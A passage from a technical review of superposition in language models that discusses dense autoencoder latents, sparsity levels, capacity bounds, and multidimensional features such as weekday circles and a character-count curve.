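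Measurements of neurons suggest that activations vary widely in size, since Tigges and colleagues could zero most of them with little loss in performance. A few very large activations also explain why Vompa's one-at-a-time decoder did well. Large values matter for capacity even if they are rare. In 4,096 dimensions, a feature with value 20 adds about 0.31 to a typical unrelated reading, which uses up more than half the margin of a feature whose active value is 1. Vompa's decoder removes much of this interference by subtracting the largest contributions before reading the others, which a single linear readout cannot do.

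Training on graded values can still produce a code that distinguishes on from off well. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports on small networks that compute the ReLU of 100 inputs with 50 neurons. Each input was active 1 percent of the time, with a value uniform between −1 and 1. After training on squared error, the networks' thresholded outputs correctly identified a single active feature in only 49 percent of tests with boolean inputs. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, gave networks that were right in every test with three active features and in 84 percent of tests with four. These networks had a higher mean squared error on the original task, 0.00119 compared with 0.00083 for the networks trained on squared error. Whether a code supports exact on/off readouts therefore depends on the training objective as well as the inputs, and a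 low average error does not guarantee them. Language models train on neither of these losses, so the result does not show which kind of code they learn.

Some interpretability researchers expect most computation in language models to be closer to continuous than to boolean. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, have a simple boolean description, but in trained models they also do many things the description leaves out. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* lists as a limitation that real features are continuous.

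The case for boolean approximations is strongest for signals that decide whether a computation runs. According to a comment on *Rotations in Superposition*, language models compute binary indicators of when to use a circuit, separately from the circuit itself. The comment cites Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that represent whether a model recognises the name of a person or thing and that control whether the model looks up facts about it. In GPT-2 small, according to the comment, a single first-layer neuron does the recognising, while the lookup it controls is presumably far more complex. A crude threshold can be enough for a switch like this, and the boolean bounds may describe it fairly well. For the values that the lookup handles, the better guide is the bound on small networks, where noise grows with every layer.

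## Sparse features and features that are active most of the time

The capacity results also assume that few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* bases this on the intuition that any piece of text expresses only a small fraction of all possible concepts. The assumption is plausible for features such as bridges and dog breeds, but less so for a word's position in its sentence, which a model can use at every word.

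### Sparsity per input and sparsity per feature

Sparsity can describe an input or a feature. Sparsity per input is the number k of features active on it. Sparsity per feature is the feature's frequency p_i, the share of inputs on which feature i is active. For language models an input usually means a token, which is a word or part of a word. The average number of active features is the sum of all the frequencies,

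average k = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m,

and this sum can be small even if some of the frequencies are large. Suppose that 20 of a million features are active half the time and the rest are active on one token in 100,000. The 20 common features contribute 10 to the average and the 999,980 rare ones contribute another 10. Only 0.002 percent of features are active on a typical token, but half of the active ones come from the same group of 20. In general, an average of k leaves room for up to 10k features with frequencies above 10 percent. A strict limit of k active features per input does not exclude dense features either, because a feature that is always on simply takes up one of the k places every time.

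Some features, such as those for position in the text, are dense because they are relevant everywhere. Others, such as those for language, topic or tone, are dense only within particular contexts. If 5 percent of a corpus's tokens are in French documents, a feature for French is active on 5 percent of tokens overall, but on every token of a French document.

Context-wide features matter for random-input guarantees because they add the same interference to a readout at every token. Suppose a readout fails on 1 percent of tokens on average. If the active features were drawn independently for each token, a 1,000-token document would have about ten failures. If the failures instead come from unlucky combinations of language, topic and tone, the readout could fail at every token in 1 percent of documents and at none in the rest.

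A feature that is always on causes little interference, because it adds a constant vector that the readouts' biases can subtract. If a boolean feature b_i is on with frequency p, subtracting its average leaves b_i − p, whose mean square is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, so a feature causes the most interference when it is on half the time.

### Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B

Sparse autoencoders regularly learn some latents that are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Researchers disagreed about whether these were faults in training or reflected something in the model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated this mainly with the public Gemma Scope autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. They called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

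Most dense latents came in opposite pairs. For each latent, Sun and colleagues looked for a partner whose encoder and decoder directions both pointed the opposite way, and multiplied the two cosine similarities to get a score, which is 1 for a perfect pair. Most dense latents with an activation frequency above 30 percent scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK autoencoders. An autoencoder's latents cannot be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can take either sign. Each pair therefore probably represents one signed variable, and there are fewer dense directions than dense latents.

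To test whether autoencoder training itself produces dense latents, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of layer 25, the model's last layer, and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder. It learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents instead, and the new autoencoder still learned dense latents. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

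This is good evidence that dense latents come from a particular part of the activation space, since a general training fault should have produced new ones elsewhere. The control removed the same number of latents but not necessarily the same amount of variance, so the result could partly reflect removing the directions along which activations vary most. The test also does not show that each dense latent is a feature. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier version of this work, reports that autoencoders with different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that the latents may span the model's dense variables without aligning with them, and that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

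They sorted the dense latents into six classes with automated tests:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole context | sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, context in all layers |
| Context-binding | the idea currently under discussion, which differs between texts | middle layers |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the choice of next token | 40 percent of dense latents in layer 25 |
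| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | 20 percent of dense latents in layer 25 |
| Meaningful words | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | early layers |
| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most | one opposite pair |

The position latents are the clearest example of features that are dense because they are always useful. Sun and colleagues projected activations onto each latent's direction and counted the latent as a position latent if the projection's rank correlation with distance from a boundary exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. Paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks inserted only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs.

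Nullspace latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, but at least some have a function. Removing one pair from the activations made the model's predictions more confident. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the factor by which the final normalisation rescales the activations. This suggests the model uses the pair's direction to change the length of its activations, and so its confidence.

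Context-binding latents seem to represent different ideas in different texts. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used another language model to judge which side of the pair each continuation resembled. For the eleven most successful pairs, it rated 2 to 5 percent of continuations unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. The directions may therefore work like registers that hold whichever idea is current. It is difficult to rule out that they instead represent some abstract property nobody has managed to describe.

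These results count against other assumptions of the model besides sparsity. Position is graded, opposite pairs suggest signed values, and a context-binding direction does not represent one fixed property of the input. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, so the rest could fit the boolean model better or worse than these.

In layer 25, the study's 21 alphabet latents made up 20 percent of the dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total. These would take up about 53 of the model's 2,304 dimensions if they all formed opposite pairs, and about 105 if none did. The middle layers have fewer dense latents, since the share of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers.

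### Whether a wrong sparsity level produces dense latents

The main reason to doubt these counts is that the researcher chooses L0, the average number of active latents, and may choose the wrong value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct L0 for a given model and dataset, and that an autoencoder with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions.

One of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's examples has two orthogonal features. The first occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both occur together on another 40 percent, and neither occurs on the rest. An autoencoder that may use only one latent per input can learn the first feature correctly, but it then misses the second whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. A latent that mixes the features in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 reconstructs both cases imperfectly, but its average error is 0.154, so training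 favours the mixture. They also prove that, for orthogonal features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if the number of active features on some inputs exceeds the number of latents the autoencoder may use.

In a larger simulation with 50 correlated features and an average of 11 active, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent, especially those for common features. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures but left many latents intact.

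This could create dense latents. A latent that mixes ten independent features, each active on 2 percent of tokens, could fire whenever any of them is present, which is 18 percent of the time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not claim that dense latents arise this way. A related post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes the opposite effect. Its toy model has 20 features, with about five active on average, and one of them is active 35 percent of the time. With L0 set to 4, the autoencoder mixed this common feature into all its other latents instead of giving it one of its own, so too low an L0 can also hide a real dense feature.

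The retraining test gives some evidence against the L0 explanation. If dense latents were mixtures forced by a low L0, the same low L0 should have produced new mixtures after Sun and colleagues removed the old ones. But removing dense directions also lowers the number of features active on each token, so a low L0 should force less mixing. Sun and colleagues varied L0 and dictionary size for one class, the latents aligned with the first principal component, and found that these neither disappeared nor became much more common. Repeating the retraining test at several values of L0 would be more decisive.

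### How many features are active at once

Published values of k range widely. At the low end, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports an average of 22.4 active latents per text in layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B. The median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6 percent were within 10 percent of theirs. But the average count still depends on the L0 the autoencoder was trained for.

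Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to measure the right L0, the average number of active latents. If latents don't mix features, most of them should have almost no projection on any given activation vector, and their directions should overlap little. Mixing raises both the projections and the overlap, so the best L0 should be where these are lowest. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, this was at 200 to 250 for autoencoders that fix L0 and at about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU autoencoders. Accuracy on a benchmark of over 100 probing tasks also peaked at around 200 to 250. In layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, the best L0 was about 200. Most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

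These estimates are rough. Some curves have broad minima, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the method is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum. Some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others more mixed, so there may be no single value that suits every latent. Still, the agreement with the probing benchmark is a reason to take 200 more seriously than 22 as an estimate of k for these small models.

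| Measurement | Active | Width d | Typical interference √(k/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 31, latents per text | 22.4 | 5,376 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12, best L0 | 200 to 250 | 2,304 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1b, layer 7, best L0 | about 200 | 2,048 | 0.31 |
| Largest Gemma 3 model, neurons needed per layer | about 4,600 | 5,376 | 0.93 |

The last row is inneratom-ai's count of neurons, which need not correspond to features.

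An interference of 0.31 is too large for a boolean readout with a margin of 0.5. About 5 percent of absent features would read as present, which is roughly 1,800 false positives per token in a dictionary of 32,768 features. The formula of Li and colleagues for recovering every feature on a typical input allows about 43 active features at a width of 2,304, and recovering 225 would need a width of about 13,900. If the estimate of 200 to 250 active features is roughly right, at least one assumption behind the formula must fail in these models. The feature vectors may be better arranged than random ones, a few strong features may matter more than the rest, or the network may tolerate many small errors. Some of the active features may also be dense and not share dimensions with the others.

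### How the bounds grow with k

Some of the theorems depend far more on k than others. To extend their construction for pairwise ANDs from two active inputs to k, Adler and Shavit build many pairs of copies of the network and randomly assign each input to one copy in each pair. A copy computes an AND correctly if it contains both of the AND's inputs and no other active ones. For any two active inputs, the chance that a given pair of copies includes such a copy is 1/2^(k−1). Ensuring that there is one for every two active inputs, in every possible set of active inputs, takes on the order of k · 2^k · log m copies, and the width grows by the same factor.

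Before the logarithm is included, the factor k · 2^k is about 2 × 10⁷ at k = 20 and about 10⁷⁰ at k = 225. For all half a trillion pairwise ANDs of a million features, the construction uses fewer than one neuron per AND only up to k = 7, with constants set to 1. It therefore gives no useful estimate of capacity at any of the activity levels in the table.

The exponential factor comes from this way of extending the construction and may not be necessary. Adler and Shavit's lower bound uses inputs with exactly two active features, so it doesn't establish how network size must grow with k. In Hänni and colleagues' single-layer proof sketch, the error when one of the two features is on is of order k²log²m/√d, so the width grows as k⁴ at a fixed error. Even k⁴ is pessimistic, because the sketch multiplies the number of neurons that respond wrongly by the largest value any of them could have. The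 expected error in the same construction is (k − 1)p, with p of order log²m/√d, so the width needed to keep it fixed grows as k².

| Result | Growth of width with k | Factor from k = 20 to k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading features, typical input | about k | about 10 |
| Reading features linearly, every input | about k² | about 100 |
| Deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues | k² | 100 |
| One layer of ANDs, proof sketch of Hänni and colleagues | k⁴ | 10,000 |
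| Adler and Shavit, construction | k · 2^k | 1.5 × 10⁵⁵ |

Dense features also increase the number of active outputs. With 20 active features, 190 of the pairwise ANDs are active, and another 50 active dense features raise that to 2,415. A network that wrote every AND back into the residual stream would pass a much less sparse input to the next layer.

### What happens without a sparsity limit

If any number of features may be active at once, superposition probably can't reduce the number of neurons needed in one layer by much more than a logarithmic factor. Adler and Shavit point out that if a single layer could compute m′ pairwise ANDs on all inputs with substantially fewer than m′/log m′ neurons, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false.

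The conjecture concerns two lists of N vectors, each made of D zeros and ones. The problem is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about N²D steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm can bring the exponent of N below 2 by any fixed amount, even when D is only a large constant times log N.

Two vectors a and b pass the test exactly when all D of the ANDs of a_i and b_i are 0, so a layer that computes these ANDs can test one pair. A rough argument shows why a small layer would speed up the whole search. Each neuron's input is the sum of a number that depends only on a and one that depends only on b. A program could compute these numbers once for each vector, then use sorting to find pairs that turn on a given set of neurons. For n neurons, this takes about N(log N)^n steps, which stays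 close to N as long as n is well below D/log D, because D is close to log N.

Counting bits gives a similar limit without any conjecture, if neurons have limited precision. When the m′ ANDs use separate pairs of inputs, their outputs can form any of 2^m′ combinations, so the layer must carry m′ bits. A million ANDs therefore need 125,000 neurons at 8 bits each. If at most 20 of the million outputs can be on, about 338 bits are enough to identify which ones are. The large savings from superposition therefore depend on sparsity, not just on how the weights are arranged.

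A model with a modest number of dense features is much less constrained than this limiting case. A hundred dense features have 4,950 pairwise ANDs. Giving each AND its own neuron would use about a third of the 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the sparse features could share the rest.

### Activity that a layer does not read

Dense features can also interfere with a layer that doesn't use them. Li and colleagues model this by adding a random Gaussian vector to the activations, independent of the features being read and with a squared length of about v². This raises the variance of the interference on each reading from k/d to (k + v²)/d.

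In their formulas for the required width, k appears once as this variance and again inside logarithms, where it determines how extreme the worst of the active readings is likely to be. Unread activity changes only the variance, because nobody needs the unread features' readings to be correct. Every required width is therefore multiplied by

(k + v²)/k = 1 + v²/k.

If a quarter of the active features are being read, and all active features have length 1, then v² = 3k and the width quadruples. The best threshold also changes, so a layer with a threshold chosen without accounting for the unread activity loses some of the benefit of optimising the threshold.

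This lets us estimate how much capacity a dense feature uses when it shares dimensions with the other features. With d = 4,096 and a million features, the limit for recovery on a typical input is about 62 active features, so each unit of squared length uses the capacity of about 4,096/62 = 66 dimensions. A feature of length 1 that is on half the time adds 0.5 to the total squared length on average, which uses the capacity of 33 dimensions. If the readouts' biases subtract its average effect, it adds only 0.25 and uses the capacity of about 17.

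The alternative is to give the feature its own dimension, orthogonal to all other feature vectors, which removes the interference. This uses fewer dimensions for any feature that is active more than about 1/66 of the time, or 1.5 percent. For computing pairwise ANDs, each unit of squared length takes about 166 dimensions, so the threshold is 0.6 percent.

The next table applies the same formulas to dense features of length 1 that are each on half the time. It shows how many sparse features can be active if the layer has to recover all of them:

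| Dense features | Shared dimensions | Shared, average subtracted | Own dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 20 | 53 | 57 | 62 |
| 100 | 19 | 40 | 61 |
| 400 | none | 1 or 2 | 56 |
| 1,000 | none | none | 48 |
| 2,048 | none | none | 33 |

A model of width 4,096 could therefore have a few hundred dense features with little loss of capacity for sparse ones, but only if the dense features have their own dimensions. Reserving a tenth of the width, about 410 dimensions, lowers the limit on active sparse features from 62 to 56 for recovery and from about 25 to 23 for pairwise ANDs. The maximum number of dense features depends on how many sparse features the layer must handle at once. With 20 active sparse features, the layer could have about 2,900 dense features if it only has to recover the sparse ones, and about 900 if it also has to compute all their pairwise ANDs.

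The case for separate dimensions is stronger if dense features have long vectors, as some seem to. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which directions with little direct effect on the next token accounted for a substantial part of the residual stream's length. A feature of length 10 that is on half the time adds 25 units of squared length even after subtracting its average. It would use up about 1,650 of the 4,096 dimensions if it shared them with other features, but would still need only one if that dimension were its own.

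The dense latents in Gemma 2 2B fit well within such a budget. The 53 to 105 dimensions estimated for layer 25 are 2 to 5 percent of its width. This estimate leaves out features that are active between 1.5 and 10 percent of the time, which would also be more efficient to store separately but don't count as dense under Sun and colleagues' definition.

It is less clear whether trained models keep dense features separate from sparse ones. Sun and colleagues found that the dense subspace stays much the same from layer 10 to layer 22, as one would expect if the model reserved dimensions for it, but they did not measure how far sparse feature vectors avoid that subspace. One could check this by computing the fraction of each sparse latent's squared length inside the dense subspace. For random vectors and a 105-dimensional subspace in layer 25, the average would be 4.6 percent, so a much lower figure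 would indicate separation. The autoencoder would need a suitable L0, because an L0 that is too low mixes common features into the other latents, which would make the two groups appear to overlap even if the model keeps them orthogonal.

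## One-dimensional features and features that need several dimensions

The sparse boolean feature model gives every feature a single direction, and a graded feature only changes how far the activations move along it. Some properties seem to need more than one dimension. In several language models, for example, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Such properties change what m and k count, and they cause more interference when a later layer needs their whole value.

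### When a feature needs several dimensions

A circle in the activations could be one feature with two coordinates, or several one-dimensional features that share a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define the difference statistically. (Engels also led the study of autoencoder errors described earlier.) They treat a feature's value on an input as a list of r numbers, which marks a point in an r-dimensional subspace. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the subspace splits the coordinates into two groups, a and b, in one of two ways:

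- a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are for place names.
- The values are a mixture. On some inputs b is 0 and only a varies, and these inputs share no points with the rest. Dog breeds with one direction each are an example, if only one breed is active at a time.

An irreducible feature cannot be split in either way. A graded feature on a single direction has nothing to split, because all its values lie on one line. A group of related directions is harder to distinguish from a multidimensional feature. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rock", "paper" and "scissors" stored as three vectors at 120 degrees to each other in one plane. The vectors overlap because the concepts are related, not because the network had too few dimensions. Only one concept is active at a time, so by the definition they are a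 mixture of three one-dimensional features.

Real data never satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. One is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, which is low for independent parts. The other is the largest share of active inputs that fall in a narrow band where one coordinate is nearly constant, which is high for a mixture.

Days of the week show why the scores are necessary. If each day is a single point, the seven points strictly count as a mixture, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains none of the other five. But a narrow band can hold at most two corners of a regular heptagon, which is 29 percent of the inputs if all days are equally common. The circle therefore scores as fairly irreducible. The result depends on whether points between the days mean anything.

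Some parts of Llama-3.1-8B's representation of numbers are independent of each other, but others are not. The model represents a number partly as points on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the period-10 circle, 3, 13 and 23 land on the same point. For whole numbers spread evenly from 1 to 100, the remainders after division by 2 and by 5 are independent, so the period-2 and period-5 parts are separable. The period-10 part depends on both remainders, so the three parts together are not independent.

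Position on a line of text is the clearest case. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break as a curve that spans about six dimensions. This count alone determines every coordinate, so the coordinates are far from independent, and a flat slice through the curve contains only a few of its points. The feature is therefore irreducible, even though it has only one degree of freedom. In the rest of this section, r is the number of dimensions a feature's values span, not its number of degrees of freedom.

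### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, then reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. All three formed circles. A further dimension encoded the strength of the representation, so the overall shape was closer to a cone. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

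To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the point on the circle from one day to another and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. Moving the point to other radii and angles showed that the angle mattered most. GPT-2 answered only 8 weekday and 10 month prompts correctly despite having the circles, so having them doesn't mean a model can calculate with them.

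The intervention shows that the plane encodes which day or month the prompt names. Any code that identified the day would pass the same test, including one with a separate direction for each of the seven days. The test doesn't show whether the model calculates by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. To work out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

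They located the addition at the last token in layer 18. Copying the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a months prompt made the model answer "February", and copying in the other direction made it answer "14". In 63 percent of the tests where the model named the wrong month, it had still computed the correct sum. The circle for the answer became readable at that token only after the addition, in layers 22 to 25. About 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of the layer's MLP, performed much of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

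This weakens the claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. But the addition still uses features with more than one dimension, because it relies on circles that represent numbers, with periods such as 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers by moving points on those circles, but only after enlarging the circles tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the activations also carry the sum.

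### Seven spokes instead of a ring

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this interpretation and found little support for it.

Moving activations around the weekday circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. The regions where the output changed little extended outwards from the centre as seven spokes, one for each day. Other researchers had previously found smooth changes, but they intervened close to the output, where few layers remained to sharpen the differences.

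They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.
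- Uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the point inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the circle. At an even split the distance from the centre fell by 21 to 27 percent.
- In excerpts from web pages, points for the same day were widely scattered. After subtracting the shift that each context gave to all seven days alike, seven clusters remained.

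The third result is especially useful because it does not depend on steering. The sensitivity result is less certain, since part of the pattern came from the output scores for the weekday names, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign that activations are natural. Weekdays are also discrete in the world, so these results provide little evidence about features such as colour.

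If the spokes are right, the weekday feature is reducible to seven graded one-dimensional features, only one of which is active at a time. This is closer to the sparse boolean feature model than a continuous ring would be, but the overlaps are far too large for theorems that assume nearly orthogonal vectors. Neighbouring corners of a heptagon overlap by cos(51.4°) = 0.62. A threshold halfway between 0.62 and 1 leaves a margin of 0.19, compared with 0.5 for orthogonal vectors, so withstanding interference from other features takes about seven times the width. Spreading the days over more dimensions would give a larger margin. Correlations in the training text can produce such circles, as the next section discusses.

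### A curve that counts characters

Position in a line does have intermediate values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and, for each character count from 1 to 150, averaged the activations after the early layers. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance among them.

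Removing these dimensions raised the model's loss mainly where the next token was a line break. In a prompt where the line had reached 42 characters, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the edit was limited to the six dimensions. These results are stronger evidence than an accurate probe. A single direction also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who relied on that result alone would have concluded that the feature is one-dimensional.

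Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough to represent the character count. First, fitting 150 distinguishable positions along a single direction requires either tiny gaps or a very long vector at the far end, and normalisation shrinks long vectors. Points on a curve can stay apart while having similar lengths. Second, more dimensions allow rotation. To detect the end of a line of text, an attention head rotates the curve for the current count until it aligns, with a slight offset, with the curve for the line's width. The inner product then peaks when only a few characters remain. With one-dimensional codes, the same operation would multiply count by width, which has no peak there.

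The curve is not a simple helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a later study, reports that an idealised helix accounted for only 18 percent of the variance in the curve of the model it examined, over counts from 20 to 300. Fine-tuning a model towards the helix gave a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for fine-tuning on the task itself. A low-dimensional curve can therefore be useful to a model even if it has no neat mathematical form.

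Other continuous properties show similar geometry. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted curves and surfaces to Llama 2-7b's activations for the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. Steering along the time curve changed the release years the model gave. To interpret the results, Modell used 5 dimensions for time and 32 for location, so r may be well above 2 for some features.

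### Tiling a curve with one-dimensional features

A defender of one-dimensional features can reply that any curve can be split into short, nearly straight pieces. If each piece has its own sparse feature, the activations are again a sum of fixed directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues take roughly this view, noting that sparse coding can still find the local structure of more complicated features.

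Claude's representation of character count supports the reply. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with two or three active at a time. These ten reconstructed the curve well, with slight kinks at the latents' directions. The reconstruction needs graded values for points between those directions. If the latents were strictly on or off, with two or three neighbours active, they would allow only 17 patterns, or one for about every nine characters. That is coarse, but the model's own representation is also imprecise, since the probes for character count had a typical error of five characters.

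Tiling creates problems for the capacity theorems. One variable becomes ten features, two or three of which count towards the k active ones. Neighbouring tiles fire together by design, so they are not independent, and their directions overlap strongly. When ten tiles are spaced evenly around a circle, each overlaps with its neighbours by cos 36° = 0.81. A dictionary that contains them fails Ivanitskiy and colleagues' exact worst-case test at k = 2, because two such neighbours contribute 1.62 to a sum that must stay below 1. The test doesn't account for distant tiles never firing together, but failing it still means that the boolean guarantee no longer applies.

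An autoencoder could avoid tiling by learning r latents that span the whole subspace. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves that an idealised decoder would find such a group if the group reconstructs the feature well and no two latents in the dictionary overlap by more than 1/(2r − 1), which is 0.09 for r = 6. Five types of autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B did not find such groups. The variance they explained levelled off only with many more latents than the subspace had dimensions. Among the latents that represented years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit, so the code was neither a compact set of coordinates nor a clean set of tiles. The paper also found that whether latents fired together often or almost never was a better guide to which ones belonged together than whether their directions were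 similar, which was a poor guide.

This affects any estimate of m or k from autoencoders. Different tilings can describe the same curve equally well, so the number of latents depends partly on the autoencoder. It may also keep an autoencoder from finding rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how to share n latents among features. If feature i has frequency p_i and receives n_i latents, training minimises

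p_1L_1(n_1) + p_2L_2(n_2) + …, with n_1 + n_2 + … = n,

where L_i is the error that remains on feature i. A boolean feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. For a curve, every extra tile reduces the error a little.

Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^(1+α), and that its error falls as n_i^(−β), where n_i is the number of latents representing it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to n, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), because adding latents to common curves reduces the loss more than giving a rare feature its first latent. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, an autoencoder with 100 times as many latents finds only 46 times as many features. A single common curve can be enough to cause this problem. In a simulation where the most frequent feature was a curve and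 all others were boolean, 100 million latents found only 3 million features when β was far below α.

The simulation shows that this failure is possible, but Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders are in this regime. Small autoencoders trained on a plain circle kept adding tiles, up to several dozen. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they do in the weekday cones and spokes, the autoencoders stopped adding tiles early.

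### Interference between subspaces

The alternative to tiling is to let each feature be a block of r dimensions. Let the columns of V_i, a matrix with d rows and r columns, be perpendicular unit vectors that span feature i's subspace. When the feature is active, its value f_i is a list of r numbers with total length 1, and otherwise f_i is 0. The activations are then

a = V_1f_1 + V_2f_2 + … + V_mf_m,

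and reading all r coordinates of feature i gives

V_iᵀa = f_i + Σ V_iᵀV_jf_j, summed over all j other than i.

If the subspaces are random, the interference follows in three steps.

1. Another active feature contributes V_jf_j, a random unit vector. Its inner product with each of feature i's r basis vectors is typically about 1/√d.
2. These r numbers together have a length of about √(r/d), which is the typical overlap between the two subspaces.
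3. With k other features active, the squared lengths add, and the interference has a length of about √(kr/d).

If a layer reads only one fixed direction in the subspace, the interference is still √(k/d). The extra factor of √r applies only when the layer reads the full value.

A cleverer arrangement can't improve much on the typical overlap. The block coherence μ is the largest overlap between any unit vector in one subspace and any unit vector in another. According to the Welch bound, which Iverson and O (2025) state in *Dimension-counting bounds for equi-isoclinic subspaces*, m subspaces must have

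μ ≥ √((mr/d − 1)/(m − 1)),

which approaches √(r/d) when m is large. For r = 1 it is the familiar limit of about 1/√d.

The required width grows more slowly than r. For a typical input, the interference in all m blocks stays below ε with probability at least about 1 − δ if

d ≥ (k/ε²)(√r + √(2 ln(m/δ)))².

This is of order k(r + log m), so the block's dimension adds to the logarithm instead of multiplying it. A block whose value has length 1 adds no more to the activations' total squared length than a single direction does.

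The table assumes a million features, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1/2, which is enough to tell from a block's length whether it is active. The widths are calculated from Gaussian tail probabilities instead of the simpler bound, so the first row is slightly better than the earlier figures of 1,530 dimensions and 26 active features. The last column estimates how many random subspaces fit into 4,096 dimensions before some pair overlaps by more than 0.2.

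| Dimensions per feature, r | Typical overlap at d = 4,096 | Width for 10 active features | Active features at d = 4,096 | Subspaces that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 1,314 | 31 | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 | 0.022 | 1,474 | 27 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 6 | 0.038 | 1,934 | 21 | 7 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 0.070 | 3,104 | 13 | 10⁶ |

A million six-dimensional features like Claude's character count would therefore fit easily, and the layer could read 21 active ones, compared with 31 one-dimensional features. If an autoencoder represented each of those 21 features with two or three active latents, about 50 latents would be active, well above the one-dimensional limit. So a high L0 is weaker evidence against the capacity formulas if many latents each cover only part of a multidimensional feature.

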